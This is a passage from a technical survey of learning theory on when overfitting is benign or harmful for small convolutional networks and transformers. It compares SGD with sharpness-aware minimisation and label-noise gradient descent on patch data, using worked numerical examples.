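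## A small convolutional network trained by stochastic gradient descent

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, locate the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting for a small convolutional network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Up to constants, the boundary is the same as the linear classifier's, even though the network can represent functions that no linear classifier can.

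### Inputs made of patches

Each input consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. The recipe for one example has four steps:

1. Choose the true class y, +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Fill one randomly chosen patch with yμ, where the signal vector μ is the same for every example.
3. Draw a noise vector ξ, whose d entries are independent normal numbers with standard deviation ν, and copy it into the other P − 1 patches.
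4. Set the label to y, or with probability δ to −y.

The data model crudely represents an image, with one patch showing the object and the rest showing background. The signal patch follows the true class, so in a mislabelled example it points the wrong way for the observed label. (The paper's definition uses the observed label for this patch, but its gradient formulas use the true class.) The best possible classifier uses only the signal patch and disagrees with a fraction δ of the observed labels.

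### The network

The network has m positive and m negative filters, each a list of d weights. A filter takes its dot product with every patch, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), replaces negative results with zero. A filter is active on a patch if the dot product is positive. The output is

f(x) = (1/m) · (total response of the positive filters − total response of the negative filters)

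and its sign is the predicted class. Training changes only the filters, while the factors +1/m and −1/m, which form the second layer, stay fixed. Every filter scans every patch, so the position of the signal doesn't matter.

Without the ReLU, the output would be a linear function of the sum of the patches, yμ + (P − 1)ξ. The sum is the two-cloud data from the linear case, with noise of standard deviation (P − 1)ν.

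### Signal and noise coefficients

The gradient for a filter is always a combination of μ and the training noise vectors ξ₁, …, ξₙ. At every point in training, a filter of sign j (+1 or −1) therefore has the form

w = w₀ + jγ · μ/‖μ‖² + (1/(P − 1)) · Σᵢ ρᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

where w₀ is its random starting value. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced this signal-noise decomposition. The coefficient γ measures signal learning, and ρᵢ measures how far the filter has memorised the noise of example i.

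As in the linear case, the weight of example i in the gradient, gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(margin of i)), shrinks as the network fits the example. A step on a batch of B examples changes the coefficients as follows:

- γ changes by η‖μ‖²/(Bm) times a difference. The first term is the sum of gᵢ over the correctly labelled examples whose signal patch activates the filter, and the second is the same sum over the mislabelled ones.
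- ρᵢ changes by η(P − 1)²‖ξᵢ‖²gᵢ/(Bm) if example i is in the batch and its noise activates the filter. It rises if the label of i matches the filter's sign and falls otherwise.

A falling ρᵢ soon stops, because the filter ceases to respond to ξᵢ. A rising ρᵢ strengthens the response and keeps the filter active.

We can roughly compare the two kinds of coefficient by taking P = 2, ν = 1, n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ‖μ‖ = 20 and δ = 0.1, using all the examples at every step, and assuming that all the gᵢ are equal.

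1. A filter is active on the signal patches of about 50 examples, of which 45 have the right label and 5 the wrong one. The net push on γ is 40 × ‖μ‖² = 16,000 units.
2. The push on a single active ρᵢ is ‖ξᵢ‖², or about 1,000,000 units. So γ grows about 0.016 times as fast as ρᵢ.
3. About half the filters of the matching sign respond to any one noise vector, so an example's margin reaches 1 when its coefficients are about 2. By then γ is about 0.032.
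4. On a new input, the signal patch adds 0.032 to the score, with the correct sign. The new noise vector overlaps slightly with the 25 or so vectors that each filter has memorised. Each overlap contributes about 2 × 0.001 with a random sign, so a filter's response to the noise is typically about 0.01.

The signal is therefore about three times as strong as the noise on new inputs, although each memorised noise vector has a coefficient about 60 times larger than γ. With ‖μ‖ = 5, γ would reach only 0.002 and the noise would outweigh the signal. The values 0.032 and 0.002 are almost the same as the linear classifier's scores for the signal at these lengths.

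In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove for P = 2 that a filter's signal coefficient γ stays within constant factors of ‖μ‖²/(dν²) times the sum of its positive noise coefficients throughout training. A ReLU has slope 1 wherever it is active, so a filter that already responds strongly grows no faster than one that responds weakly. Signal and noise therefore grow in a roughly fixed proportion, which determines the test error, so more training doesn't change the outcome.

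In general, the signal contributes about n‖μ‖²/((P − 1)²ν²d) to a new input's score and the noise about √(n/d). The network predicts well only if the square of their ratio, n‖μ‖⁴/((P − 1)⁴ν⁴d), is large.

### Why the wrong labels do not reverse the signal

The calculation assumed that all examples have equal weight in the gradient. Kou and colleagues prove that the weights gᵢ of any two training examples never differ by more than a constant factor. An example with a small margin has a larger gᵢ, so its noise coefficients grow faster and its margin catches up, which keeps the margins of any two examples within a constant of each other. Without this bound, mislabelled examples that were much harder to fit could keep a large gᵢ while the others shrank, and push γ down. Because the weights stay comparable, the correctly labelled majority always outweighs the mislabelled examples if δ is small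 enough.

The constant can be large. In a simulation with 20 examples, ‖μ‖ = 5, d = 100 and δ = 0.1, the largest and smallest margins differed by up to about 6. That gap allows the weights to differ by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, in which case the argument would hold only for flip rates below roughly one in 400. The trained network still reached a test error of 0.1, the lowest possible, so this limit on the flip rate seems much stricter than necessary.

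Small batches complicate the analysis. With two examples per batch and δ = 0.1, 1% of batches contain only wrong labels, and a step on such a batch lowers γ. Noise coefficients also grow unevenly, because each step updates only the coefficients of the examples in its batch. Chen and colleagues therefore track training over whole epochs, or passes over the data. They show that the gradient weights stay comparable across the batches of an epoch, and that enough batches contain a good number of correct labels. After an early stage, γ is so large that its changes within an epoch no longer affect which signal patches activate a filter.

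### The SGD threshold

Their theorem states that, for any ε > 0, SGD with a suitably small step size brings the training loss below ε with high probability, whatever the strength of the signal. The test error depends on the signal:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁·dP⁴ν⁴, the test error is at most δ + ε.
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃·dP⁴ν⁴, the test error is at least δ + 0.1.

C₁ and C₃ are unspecified constants. Each misclassified example adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the summed loss, so a network with a low enough training loss fits every label. The network therefore interpolates on both sides of the threshold.

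With P = 2, ν = 1 and n = 100, and ignoring constants, the critical length of μ is 20 for d = 1,000,000 and 63 for d = 100,000,000. Multiplying d by 100 raises the critical length by a factor of about 3.2, and multiplying n by 10 lowers it by a factor of 1.8. The paper also states the threshold with (P − 1)⁴ in place of P⁴, which gives 10 and 32. The two versions differ by at most a constant factor, and with P = 2 the second matches the linear classifier's boundary, ‖μ‖ = (d/n)^(1/4).

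The theorem also limits how strong the signal can be, because it assumes that d is at least of order n‖μ‖²/(P²ν²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, ‖μ‖ can be at most 200 for d = 1,000,000 and 2,000 for d = 100,000,000. Within these limits γ never grows much larger than the noise coefficients, so the network memorises both correctly labelled and mislabelled examples.

The harmful half is harder to prove, because it must show that the network fails. For P = 2, Kou and colleagues write the test error as δ + (1 − 2δ)q, where q is the probability that the network gets the true class wrong, and bound q from below:

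1. When the signal is weak, there is a fixed shift v, no longer than 0.06ν, that changes the network's response to noise by several times the signal's whole contribution.
2. Among the four noise vectors ξ, ξ + v, −ξ and −ξ + v, at least one must therefore produce a response that outweighs the signal.
3. So short a shift hardly changes how likely a noise vector is. The four cases are thus almost equally probable, and the noise outweighs the signal in at least 22% of new inputs.
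4. The noise is independent of the class, so it favours the wrong class half the time, and q is at least 11%.

With q = 0.11, the excess risk is at least 0.1 for flip rates up to about 4.5%, consistent with the theorem's assumption that δ is small.

### How the activation function changes the race

Two groups published the first benign-overfitting theorems for networks of this kind at about the same time. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, studied two-cloud data and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of any width. Its activation function is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. They allow an adversary to choose which labels to corrupt, up to a small constant fraction δ, and prove that gradient descent fits every label with a test error of at most

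δ + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd))

for noise with a variance of order 1 in each direction. The bound shows that overfitting is benign when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d, but it doesn't show what happens below that. It also applies beyond the regime in which very wide networks behave like linear models with fixed features, because the weights move far from their starting values after a single step.

Cao and colleagues proved that overfitting in the patch model with P = 2 can be benign or harmful. They assumed clean labels, noise perpendicular to μ, and the activation max(0, z)^q with q above 2. Which case occurs depends on the signal-to-noise ratio SNR = ‖μ‖/(ν√d), the length of μ divided by that of a typical noise vector. Up to logarithmic factors, the network learns the signal if n·SNR^q is above 1 and memorises the noise if it is below 1.

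With this activation, a filter grows faster the more strongly it responds, so small early differences compound. At the start, a filter with random weights of size σ₀ responds to the signal with strength about σ₀‖μ‖ and to a noise vector with strength about σ₀ν√d. The network learns the signal from all n examples but each noise vector from only one. A coefficient reaches order 1 after a number of steps proportional to ‖μ‖^(−q) for the signal and n(ν√d)^(−q) for the noise. The signal coefficient therefore reaches order 1 first if n‖μ‖^q exceeds (ν√d)^q, which is the stated boundary. Once either kind of coefficient reaches order 1, the network fits the training labels, the gradients shrink and the other kind stays near its small initial value.

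So in the benign case the network hardly memorises anything. Frei and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to, because its labels are clean, whereas their own network must memorise noise to fit the wrong labels. Kou and colleagues combined the two lines of work by proving both the benign and the harmful case for the plain ReLU with flipped labels, and Chen and colleagues extended the result to small batches and more patches.

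### What a better training rule could gain

On two-cloud data, no training rule could move the boundary much. Frei and colleagues cite a result by Giraud and Verzelen (2019) that, with normal noise of variance 1 and clean labels, the worst-case test error of any method is at least of order exp(−c·min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)) for some constant c. If n‖μ‖⁴ is well below d, the data don't contain enough information to find μ reliably.

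Patch data contain much more information, because every input includes an exact copy of μ or −μ. Comparing the patches of two examples reveals the vector they share up to sign, however short it is, and a majority vote over the labels determines the sign. A method that did this would have a test error close to δ even when the signal was far below the threshold for SGD. Harmful overfitting in this model is therefore due to the training method, and a different optimiser may avoid it. Chen and colleagues prove that sharpness-aware minimisation, used early in training, lowers the required signal to a level that barely depends on d.

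In simulations with 20 clean examples, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 also slightly widened the range of conditions under which overfitting was benign, though the range remained smaller than with sharpness-aware minimisation.

### Transformers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, studied a two-layer transformer, whose attention layer computes how strongly each part of the input influences the others. Each input has two tokens, one with a signal vector and one with noise. The two classes have perpendicular signal vectors of the same length, and a fraction of the labels is flipped. Trained by gradient descent, the transformer overfits benignly when n·SNR² is at least of constant order and harmfully when it is at most of constant order.

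The table compares the boundaries for n = 100 and ν = 1, leaving out constants. Neither dimension is large enough for the assumptions of the cubed-ReLU and transformer theorems, so the table shows only how the boundaries scale.

| Model | Boundary | Critical ‖μ‖, d = 1,000,000 | Critical ‖μ‖, d = 100,000,000 | Harmful side bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | n‖μ‖⁴ = dν⁴ | 10 | 32 | error |
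| ReLU network, P = 2 (Kou and colleagues) | n‖μ‖⁴ = dν⁴ | 10 | 32 | error |
| Cubed-ReLU network, clean labels (Cao and colleagues) | n·SNR³ = 1 | 215 | 2,154 | loss |
| Transformer (Zhang and colleagues) | n·SNR² = 1 | 100 | 1,000 | loss |

The transformer seems to need a much stronger signal than the ReLU network, but the last column qualifies the comparison. Below the transformer's boundary, the theorem guarantees that the test loss is at least 0.48 for clean labels. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.69, so one that gave every new input a tiny score of the correct sign would also have a loss above 0.48 while making no errors. The linear classifier is nearly in this position at ‖μ‖ = 20. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a low classification error for the transformer well below n·SNR² = 1. The result for the cubed ReLU has the same limitation.

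The transformer theorem also assumes a far larger dimension. For a signal shorter than the noise, d must be at least n⁴/(SNR·ε)⁴, where ε is the target training loss. With 100 examples at the boundary and ε = 0.1, d must be at least 10¹⁶.

### When memorised noise is useful

In all these models the noise carries no information about the class, so memorising it can only do harm. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, doubt that this holds for real images. They note that harmful overfitting is rare in large networks, and that Feldman and Zhang (2020) found in experiments that memorising unusual examples was necessary for near-optimal accuracy.

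They let the noise differ between classes. An example of class k has a signal patch uₖ and a noise patch Aₖζ, where ζ is random and the matrix Aₖ determines the directions in which that class varies. There can be more than two classes, of unequal sizes, and the labels are clean. Class k gets a low test error if, for every other class j,

nₖ²‖uₖ‖⁴ ≫ nⱼ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖_F²

where nₖ is the number of training examples in class k. If all classes have the same isotropic noise and equal sizes, this reduces to the condition that n‖μ‖⁴ must be much larger than d.

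When the signal is too weak, memorised noise can still help if it resembles new noise from the same class more than it resembles noise from other classes. Suppose the noise of each class varies in 1,000 directions, and two classes of equal size share 100 of them. Then ‖AₖᵀAₖ‖_F², which measures similarity within class k, is 1,000, and ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖_F², which measures similarity between classes k and j, is 100. Xu and Chen prove that a high ratio of the first to the second leads to a low error on "long-tailed" inputs. If the classes share all their directions, the ratio is 1 and memorisation doesn't help.

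Xu and Chen define long-tailed inputs as those whose noise strongly activates the trained filters of their own class, so their guarantee is narrower than the term suggests. They show that such inputs usually do not activate another class's filters more strongly, but they do not bound the error on the rest of the class. Their error bound also rises when other classes have more training examples. They use this to explain why accuracy on small groups can improve when training uses fewer examples from large ones, though a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error.

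### How large the dimension has to be

The proofs for the ReLU network require d to be at least of order n². Two noise vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d of their squared length, so the overlaps from n memorised examples stay small compared with an example's own coefficient only if n/√d is small. This has to hold for every example throughout training. The constants make the requirement much stricter. With 100 examples, a million epochs and a 1% chance of failure, the inequality that Chen and colleagues use requires d to be at least 1.7 trillion, so the critical lengths of 20 and 63 illustrate the formula at dimensions that the proof doesn't cover.

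Real data are much further from meeting the quadratic condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 images, so d is smaller than n, let alone n². The simulation by Kou and colleagues suggests that the condition is not necessary, since its network reached the best possible error with d = 100 and n² = 400.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, prove a benign overfitting result for d proportional to n. They train a two-layer leaky ReLU network on two-cloud data with the hinge loss. Their proof uses the fact that the n noise vectors together form a well-conditioned matrix when d is a large enough multiple of n, rather than tracking the overlaps between individual noise vectors. Training stops after finitely many steps. By then the network fits every label, and the length of its weights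 is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for a linear separator. The network has to use the signal to fit both the clean and the wrong labels with such short weights.

Their bounds leave a gap between benign and harmful overfitting. For noise of variance 1 in each direction and k wrong labels, they guarantee benign overfitting when ‖μ‖ is above a constant times √(d/k), and harmful overfitting when it is below a constant. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 10, these limits are about 316 and 1, ignoring constants, and the boundary of 10 lies between them. The gap closes, up to constants, when k and d are both proportional to n. The error on clean test labels is then about exp(−d/k), up to constants in the exponent. This error doesn't shrink as n grows, so overfitting is tempered, though the error is tiny if d is many times k. The bounds also weaken as the leaky ReLU's slope for negative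 inputs approaches zero, and they don't cover the plain ReLU.

*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) shows that benign overfitting doesn't, in principle, require a high dimension. For regression on inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, specially chosen starting weights make both training error and excess risk go to zero as n grows. The network fits the leftover noise with narrow spikes, each covering a small cap of the sphere, much as the spiky-smooth kernels do. The typical size of the spikes at a new input is at most √(n·a^(d−1)), where a controls the size of the caps. For d = 3, n = 1,000 and a = 0.001, this is 0.03. Ordinary random starting weights don't have this structure, so the result doesn't show that standard training overfits benignly in fixed dimension.

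### More than one signal direction

The signal in the patch model is also unusually simple, because it is one fixed vector that separates the classes and has no noise added to it. Xu and Chen allow one signal vector per class but require these vectors to be perpendicular to one another and to the noise. Karhadkar and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Xu and others for data in an XOR pattern, which no linear classifier can separate. Benign overfitting is possible there too, but the proof assumes that d is at least of order n⁵, which is 10 billion for 100 examples.

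The threshold contains the factor P⁴ because all P − 1 noise patches contain the same vector, so their contributions add up fully. A linear approximation suggests that if the noise were independent across patches, the contributions would partly cancel, reducing the factor to P². With P = 16, the factor would then multiply the critical length of μ by 4 instead of 16.

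## The same network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation

When SGD trains the patch network, it overfits harmfully on signals that a better method could find. Chen and colleagues prove that using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) for the first part of training largely prevents this. Overfitting is then benign if the signal vector μ is longer than about Pν, up to logarithmic factors, almost regardless of the input dimension d.

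### The threshold for SAM

The theorem covers a training run in two phases. First, SAM trains the network on batches of B examples with a radius ρ of order m√B/(Pν√d), where m is the number of filters of each sign. Ordinary SGD then continues from those weights until the training loss falls below ε. With high probability, the finished network has test error at most δ + ε. It also fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so it overfits benignly.

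The table compares the signal lengths that the two theorems require for P = 2, ν = 1 and n = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms. The radius is for m = 10 and B = 10.

| Dimension d | Length of a noise vector | Signal needed with SGD | Signal needed with SAM first | SAM radius ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 63 | 2 | 0.0016 |

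The remaining requirement is needed because noise can cause errors even after perfect training. Suppose every positive filter pointed along μ and every negative one along −μ. A new noise vector would still have a random component along μ with standard deviation ν, and the same vector appears in P − 1 patches. The network would then get the true class wrong with probability Φ(−‖μ‖/((P − 1)ν)). For P = 2 and ν = 1, this is 16% when ‖μ‖ = 1, 2.3% when ‖μ‖ = 2 and about three in ten million when ‖μ‖ = 5. The probability does not depend on the dimension, because only the noise component along μ affects the prediction.

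The logarithms matter at these sizes. The proof requires ‖μ‖² to exceed a constant times P²ν²·log(n/p), where p is the accepted probability of failure. With n = 100 and p = 1%, the logarithm raises the 2 in the table to about 6. SAM then has no advantage at d = 10,000, and its advantage at d = 1,000,000 is 6 against 20.

Chen and colleagues do not prove that SAM fails below its threshold, so a length of Pν is sufficient but may not be necessary. The two theorems also assume different standard deviations for the starting weights, of order 1/(Pν√d) for SAM and at most about √n/(Pνd) for SGD, which is 100 times smaller when n = 100 and d = 1,000,000.

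### How SAM keeps filters from memorising noise

SAM computes its gradient after moving the weights uphill on the loss, and in this network that move changes which filters are active on a patch. Only active filters receive an update from that patch.

For example, let d = 1,000,000, ‖μ‖ = 5, m = 10 and B = 10, with the radius of 0.016 from the table. Suppose a positive filter has a small random response of 0.03 to the noise vector ξ of a training example labelled +1.

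1. At the start, every example in the batch has a gradient weight of about ½. The gradient for all 20 filters together has a length of about 50, almost all of it from noise vectors.
2. Ordinary SGD would add a multiple of ξ to this filter, because a stronger response to ξ raises the example's margin.
3. The uphill move does the opposite. It subtracts 0.0000016·ξ, and since ξ has a squared length of 1,000,000, the response falls by 1.6, from 0.03 to about −1.6.
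4. At the uphill point the filter is therefore inactive on ξ, and the gradient there has no component from ξ.
5. SAM applies that gradient to the original weights, so the filter's noise coefficient for this example does not change.

If the filter was initially inactive on ξ, neither gradient contains ξ, apart from small disturbances. These arise because the other noise vectors in the batch overlap slightly with ξ, which shifts the filter's response by about 0.004. Occasionally this activates a filter whose response was just below zero, and one small update moves the filter towards memorising ξ. The next time the example comes up, the filter is active and the uphill move switches it off.

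Negative filters that respond to ξ lower the example's margin, so SAM's uphill step strengthens their response and they remain active. The update then weakens the response until it reaches zero. Under SAM, filters can therefore lose a response to ξ that lowers the margin but cannot develop one that raises it.

The same mechanism cannot stop a filter from learning the signal. Every signal patch is either μ or −μ, so a filter that stops responding to one starts responding to the other. Suppose the uphill move makes a positive filter inactive on μ. The filter is then active on −μ, which belongs to class −1, so its response pushes the output towards the wrong class. The update corrects this by subtracting a multiple of −μ from the filter, which adds a multiple of μ. The signal coefficient γ therefore grows whether the filter is active on μ or −μ, as long as most examples are correctly labelled.

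Chen and colleagues prove that every positive noise coefficient stays at or below 1/12 throughout the SAM phase, compared with a bound of order log d under SGD. The phase lasts mB/(12nη‖μ‖²) epochs, by which time γ has reached a constant that depends on neither d nor n. The network's output on each training example stays small, so all the gradient weights remain between 0.3 and 0.7, and every example keeps contributing almost fully to the signal's growth. Under SGD, these weights shrink as the network memorises its examples, and the signal stops growing too early.

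The phase has to be long because γ grows slowly. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 5, it grows about a thousand times more slowly than a noise coefficient would under plain gradient descent. Raising γ to 0.05 takes roughly 25 times as long as plain gradient descent would need to memorise every example to a margin of 1.

### What remains after the switch to SGD

At the end of the SAM phase, the network has not fitted the wrong labels. It fits them in the second phase by memorising noise, as a network trained with SGD from a random start does. The noise coefficients grow to about the same size as in a network trained with SGD throughout, so SAM only postpones the memorisation.

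The network keeps the signal it learned in the first phase, and γ continues to rise slowly in the second because correctly labelled examples still outnumber mislabelled ones. In the example, γ is at least 0.05 by the time the network has fitted all labels, and the memorised noise changes a filter's response to a new input by about 0.01. Training with SGD from the start would have given a γ of only 0.002. The two networks end up with similar amounts of memorised noise, but the signal is about 25 times stronger in the one that began with sharpness-aware minimisation.

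This also explains why SAM has to come first. Once SGD has fitted the labels, the gradient weights are small, so a later SAM phase would have little gradient left to build the signal.

### The heatmap experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data. They trained a network with m = 10 on 20 examples. The examples had no flipped labels, and their noise had standard deviation 1. They varied d from 1,000 to about 20,000 and the signal length from 0 to 10. Each run took 100 full-batch steps with a step size of 0.01, which brought the training loss below 0.05. For each setting they measured the error on 1,000 new inputs, averaged it over 10 runs, and plotted the results as a heatmap.

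Under gradient descent, the signal needed for a low test error grew with the dimension, as the SGD theorem predicts. Ignoring constants, the (P − 1) form of the theorem's threshold is 2.7 at d = 1,000 and 5.6 at d = 20,000 for P = 2. With SAM at a radius of 0.03, the region of low test error was clearly larger. The comparison gave the same result with batches of 10 examples.

The experiment tests whether the network uses the signal or the noise when either would explain the labels. Because all the labels were correct, it does not show whether SAM helps a network that must also fit wrong labels.

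The experiment also used a smaller radius than the theorem does. For m = 10, B = 20 and P = 2, the theorem's formula gives 0.71 at d = 1,000 and 0.16 at d = 20,000, ignoring constant factors, while the experiment used 0.03 throughout. By the arithmetic of the worked example, a radius of 0.03 lowers the response to a memorised noise vector by only about 0.07 at d = 1,000 and 0.3 at d = 20,000. PyTorch's usual starting weights give typical responses of about 0.6. If Chen and colleagues' code used starting weights of that scale, then at the start of training SAM switched off only the more weakly responding filters, and the benefit did not require the complete switch-off that the theorem describes.

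### How far the theorem reaches

The right radius depends on the noise level, the dimension and the number of patches. A radius that is too small leaves the filters active. If it is far too large, the slight overlaps between noise vectors grow in proportion to the radius and begin to switch inactive filters on. The right time to switch to SGD depends on ‖μ‖, which a user would not know. In practice, people choose the radius and the switching time by trial on held-out data.

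Like the SGD result, the theorem also assumes that d is at least of order n², the flip rate is small, there is one fixed signal vector, and the noise is independent of the class. The last assumption matters most for SAM. Xu and Chen argue that memorised noise helps on unusual inputs when the noise differs between classes. If they are right, SAM could lose some of this benefit by postponing memorisation, and the theorem does not cover that case.

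### Flatness or noise suppression

Chen and colleagues offer an alternative to the flatness argument, based on the order in which the network learns things. They point out that earlier theories of SAM use the Hessian and therefore need a smooth loss. With ReLU filters, a tiny change in the weights can switch a filter on or off and abruptly change the gradient's direction, which the Hessian does not capture.

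The theorem does not cover the sharpness of the final network, and a rough calculation suggests that SAM does not make it flatter. For the logistic loss, an example with a large margin contributes curvature in proportion to its loss. Suppose training stops at a loss of 0.01 in the example with n = 100 and m = 10. About five filters respond to each memorised noise vector, and together they produce a largest curvature of about 5. The signal direction contributes about 0.01. The memorised noise is the same size whether or not SAM was used first, so at equal training loss both networks have a largest curvature of about 5, even though the SAM network predicts almost perfectly and the other predicts poorly.

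Sharpness may still describe what happens during the SAM phase. A filter needs to move only 0.001 to gain a response of 1 to a noise vector of length 1,000, and an equally small move in the opposite direction erases that response. Gaining a response of 1 to a signal of length 5 takes a move of 0.2. Fitting an example through its noise is therefore fragile in the sense that SAM penalises, while fitting it through the signal is not. On this view, SAM suppresses noise because fitting it is the sharp way to lower the loss. For this network, however, the calculation rules out the further conclusion that the final solution is flat.

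A second analysis reaches a similar mechanism without the ReLU's kink. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, study patch data with a cubic activation, z³, which is smooth. Each input contains either a strong feature, which the network learns quickly, or a weak one, which it learns slowly, and the rest is noise. They compare one SAM step with one gradient descent step from the same weights. For noise that the filter is memorising, the SAM gradient equals the ordinary one times a factor of

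1 − (3ρ′/n) · g · |wᵀξ| · ‖ξ‖²

where ρ′ is the radius divided by the length of the gradient, and g is the example's gradient weight. The factor falls as the filter's response wᵀξ grows, so SAM brakes hardest on the noise that the filter has already memorised most. With a cubic activation this matters because, under gradient descent, strong responses grow fastest. SAM slows the memorisation here, whereas with the ReLU it stops it.

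Nguyen and colleagues prove this only for early training, with a small radius and a large data set, and they ignore the overlaps between different noise vectors. They expect the result to hold throughout training but do not show it. Slower noise learning in a single step also does not imply a lower test error at the end of training.

Their experiments provide more indirect evidence. If SAM helps by strengthening slowly learned features without strengthening noise, then changing the data might do the same. They identified the examples that a network had not learned early in training, about 30–40% of the data, and used an image generator to produce new versions that kept the features but changed the noise. Ordinary SGD on this enlarged data set beat SAM on the original data on the image benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Repeating the slow examples more than once hurt accuracy, as one would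 expect if the network memorised their noise. These results show that strengthening features while suppressing noise can improve accuracy, but they do not show that SAM's gains on images come from this.

### Data that the network must forget

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without training again from scratch. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use the same patch data and ReLU network to ask what SAM does in this setting. They analyse a method called NegGrad, which minimises

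α · (average loss on retained examples) − (1 − α) · (average loss on examples to forget)

with a weight α between 0 and 1. The minus sign makes the network worse at the examples it should forget.

For a retained example, SAM's uphill move still switches off filters that respond to the example's noise and match its label. When an example is to be forgotten, training reverses the sign of its loss, so the uphill move strengthens the response of these filters instead. They stay active, so SAM keeps updating them, as SGD would. Tang and Khanna conclude that SAM's noise coefficients stay of constant order for retained data but can grow to order log d for forgotten data, the same order as under SGD.

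The lemma behind this conclusion covers only the filters that match the example's label, but the reversed sign also affects the others. To misclassify a forgotten example, the network can make the opposing filters respond more strongly to that example's noise. SAM's uphill move lowers these filters' response and, by the arithmetic of the worked example, should switch them off. If so, SAM loses its protection for only half of the filters. However, the pretrained network starts with larger responses than a randomly initialised one, so a fixed radius may be too small to switch any filters off.

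Tang and Khanna also prove that SAM still predicts well on new data when the signal is too weak for SGD, provided that the signal's length is at least a constant and the share of examples to forget tends to zero. They derive that SGD needs a retain weight α about ‖μ‖² times larger than SAM's to learn the signal equally well. This cannot hold literally for long signals, because at ‖μ‖ = 5 SAM's weight would be at most 1/25, while their theorems require at least ½.

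The experiments removed the influence of about 5% of the training images from ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each resulting network was scored by comparing its accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images with that of a network retrained without the forgotten images. In networks pretrained with SGD, replacing SGD with SAM in the unlearning method NegGrad raised the average score from 81.8 to 83.5 on CIFAR-100 and from 83.8 to 84.6 on ImageNet. SAM kept more accuracy on the retained and test images, but SGD often forgot more thoroughly.

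That trade-off motivated a method that assigns different weights of the network to the two tasks. It trains one part with SAM on the retained data and the other to reach a sharp fit to the forgotten data. On ImageNet this raised the average score to 87.7. Memorising the noise in particular examples is useful when the goal is to change the model's behaviour only on those examples.

### Flipping labels at random during training

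Other training rules can also limit noise memorisation. Label-noise gradient descent flips each training label with a small probability q, redrawing the flips at every step. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* that this rule succeeds on patch data with weak signals where plain gradient descent fails. It needs one gradient per step instead of SAM's two.

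The flips limit how far the network can memorise an example:

1. An example with margin z has a gradient weight of 1/(1 + e^z) when its label is unflipped, which pushes the margin up.
2. When its label is flipped, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the push is downwards.
3. With q = 0.1 and a margin of 0, both weights are ½, and the average push is upwards.
4. At a margin of about 2.2 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Nine small pushes upwards then balance one large push downwards, so memorisation stalls.

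Under plain gradient descent, the margins grow without limit. Huang and colleagues prove that with the flips, the noise coefficients level off at a constant while the signal keeps growing. A likely reason is that the flips disturb each noise vector separately, while their effects on the signal, which all the examples share, largely average out.

The network uses a squared ReLU, max(0, z)². Each example has two patches and a correct label, and the noise is perpendicular to μ. When n·SNR² is below about 1, where SNR = ‖μ‖/(ν√d), plain gradient descent brings the training loss to zero but has a test error of at least 24%. Label-noise gradient descent keeps the training loss at a positive constant but has a test error of at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C.

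This result is therefore about avoiding memorisation. All the training labels are correct, so a network that has learned the signal can classify every training example correctly without memorising anything, even though its loss stays positive. If some labels were wrong, a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation would probably not fit them, and so would not interpolate.

Huang and colleagues stress that their theorem, unlike the SAM theorem, does not require a minimum signal length. Part of the difference comes from the data, because the minimum length for SAM reflects the component of new noise along μ, and noise perpendicular to μ has no such component.

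The theorem also requires the starting weights to be large enough relative to n and d and small enough relative to the signal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both conditions can hold only if d is at least n⁴ and ‖μ‖ is at most νd^(1/8)/n. For 100 examples and d = 100,000,000, the signal can be no longer than 0.1ν. SAM's theorem covers signals above about 2ν, so at these sizes no signal length satisfies both theorems. By the paper's comparison of running times, the rule would also need about 100 million times as many steps to learn so short a signal as plain gradient descent needs to fit the labels.

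The experiments suggest the benefit holds under broader conditions than the proof assumes. Huang and colleagues trained an image network on part of CIFAR-10 and added increasing noise to the fine detail of the pictures. Label-noise gradient descent beat plain gradient descent, and its lead grew as the noise increased.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, connect the two rules more directly. They study regression with a two-layer network that has no activation function and trains both layers. They prove that label noise drives a very wide network out of the regime in which it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The noise makes the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights. The weights then align with the true solution. They report that SAM causes the same transition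 and also leads to sparser networks. Their inputs contain no noise patches and a perfect solution exists, so the result concerns how features form and does not show where overfitting becomes harmful.

### Larger steps and sign-based steps

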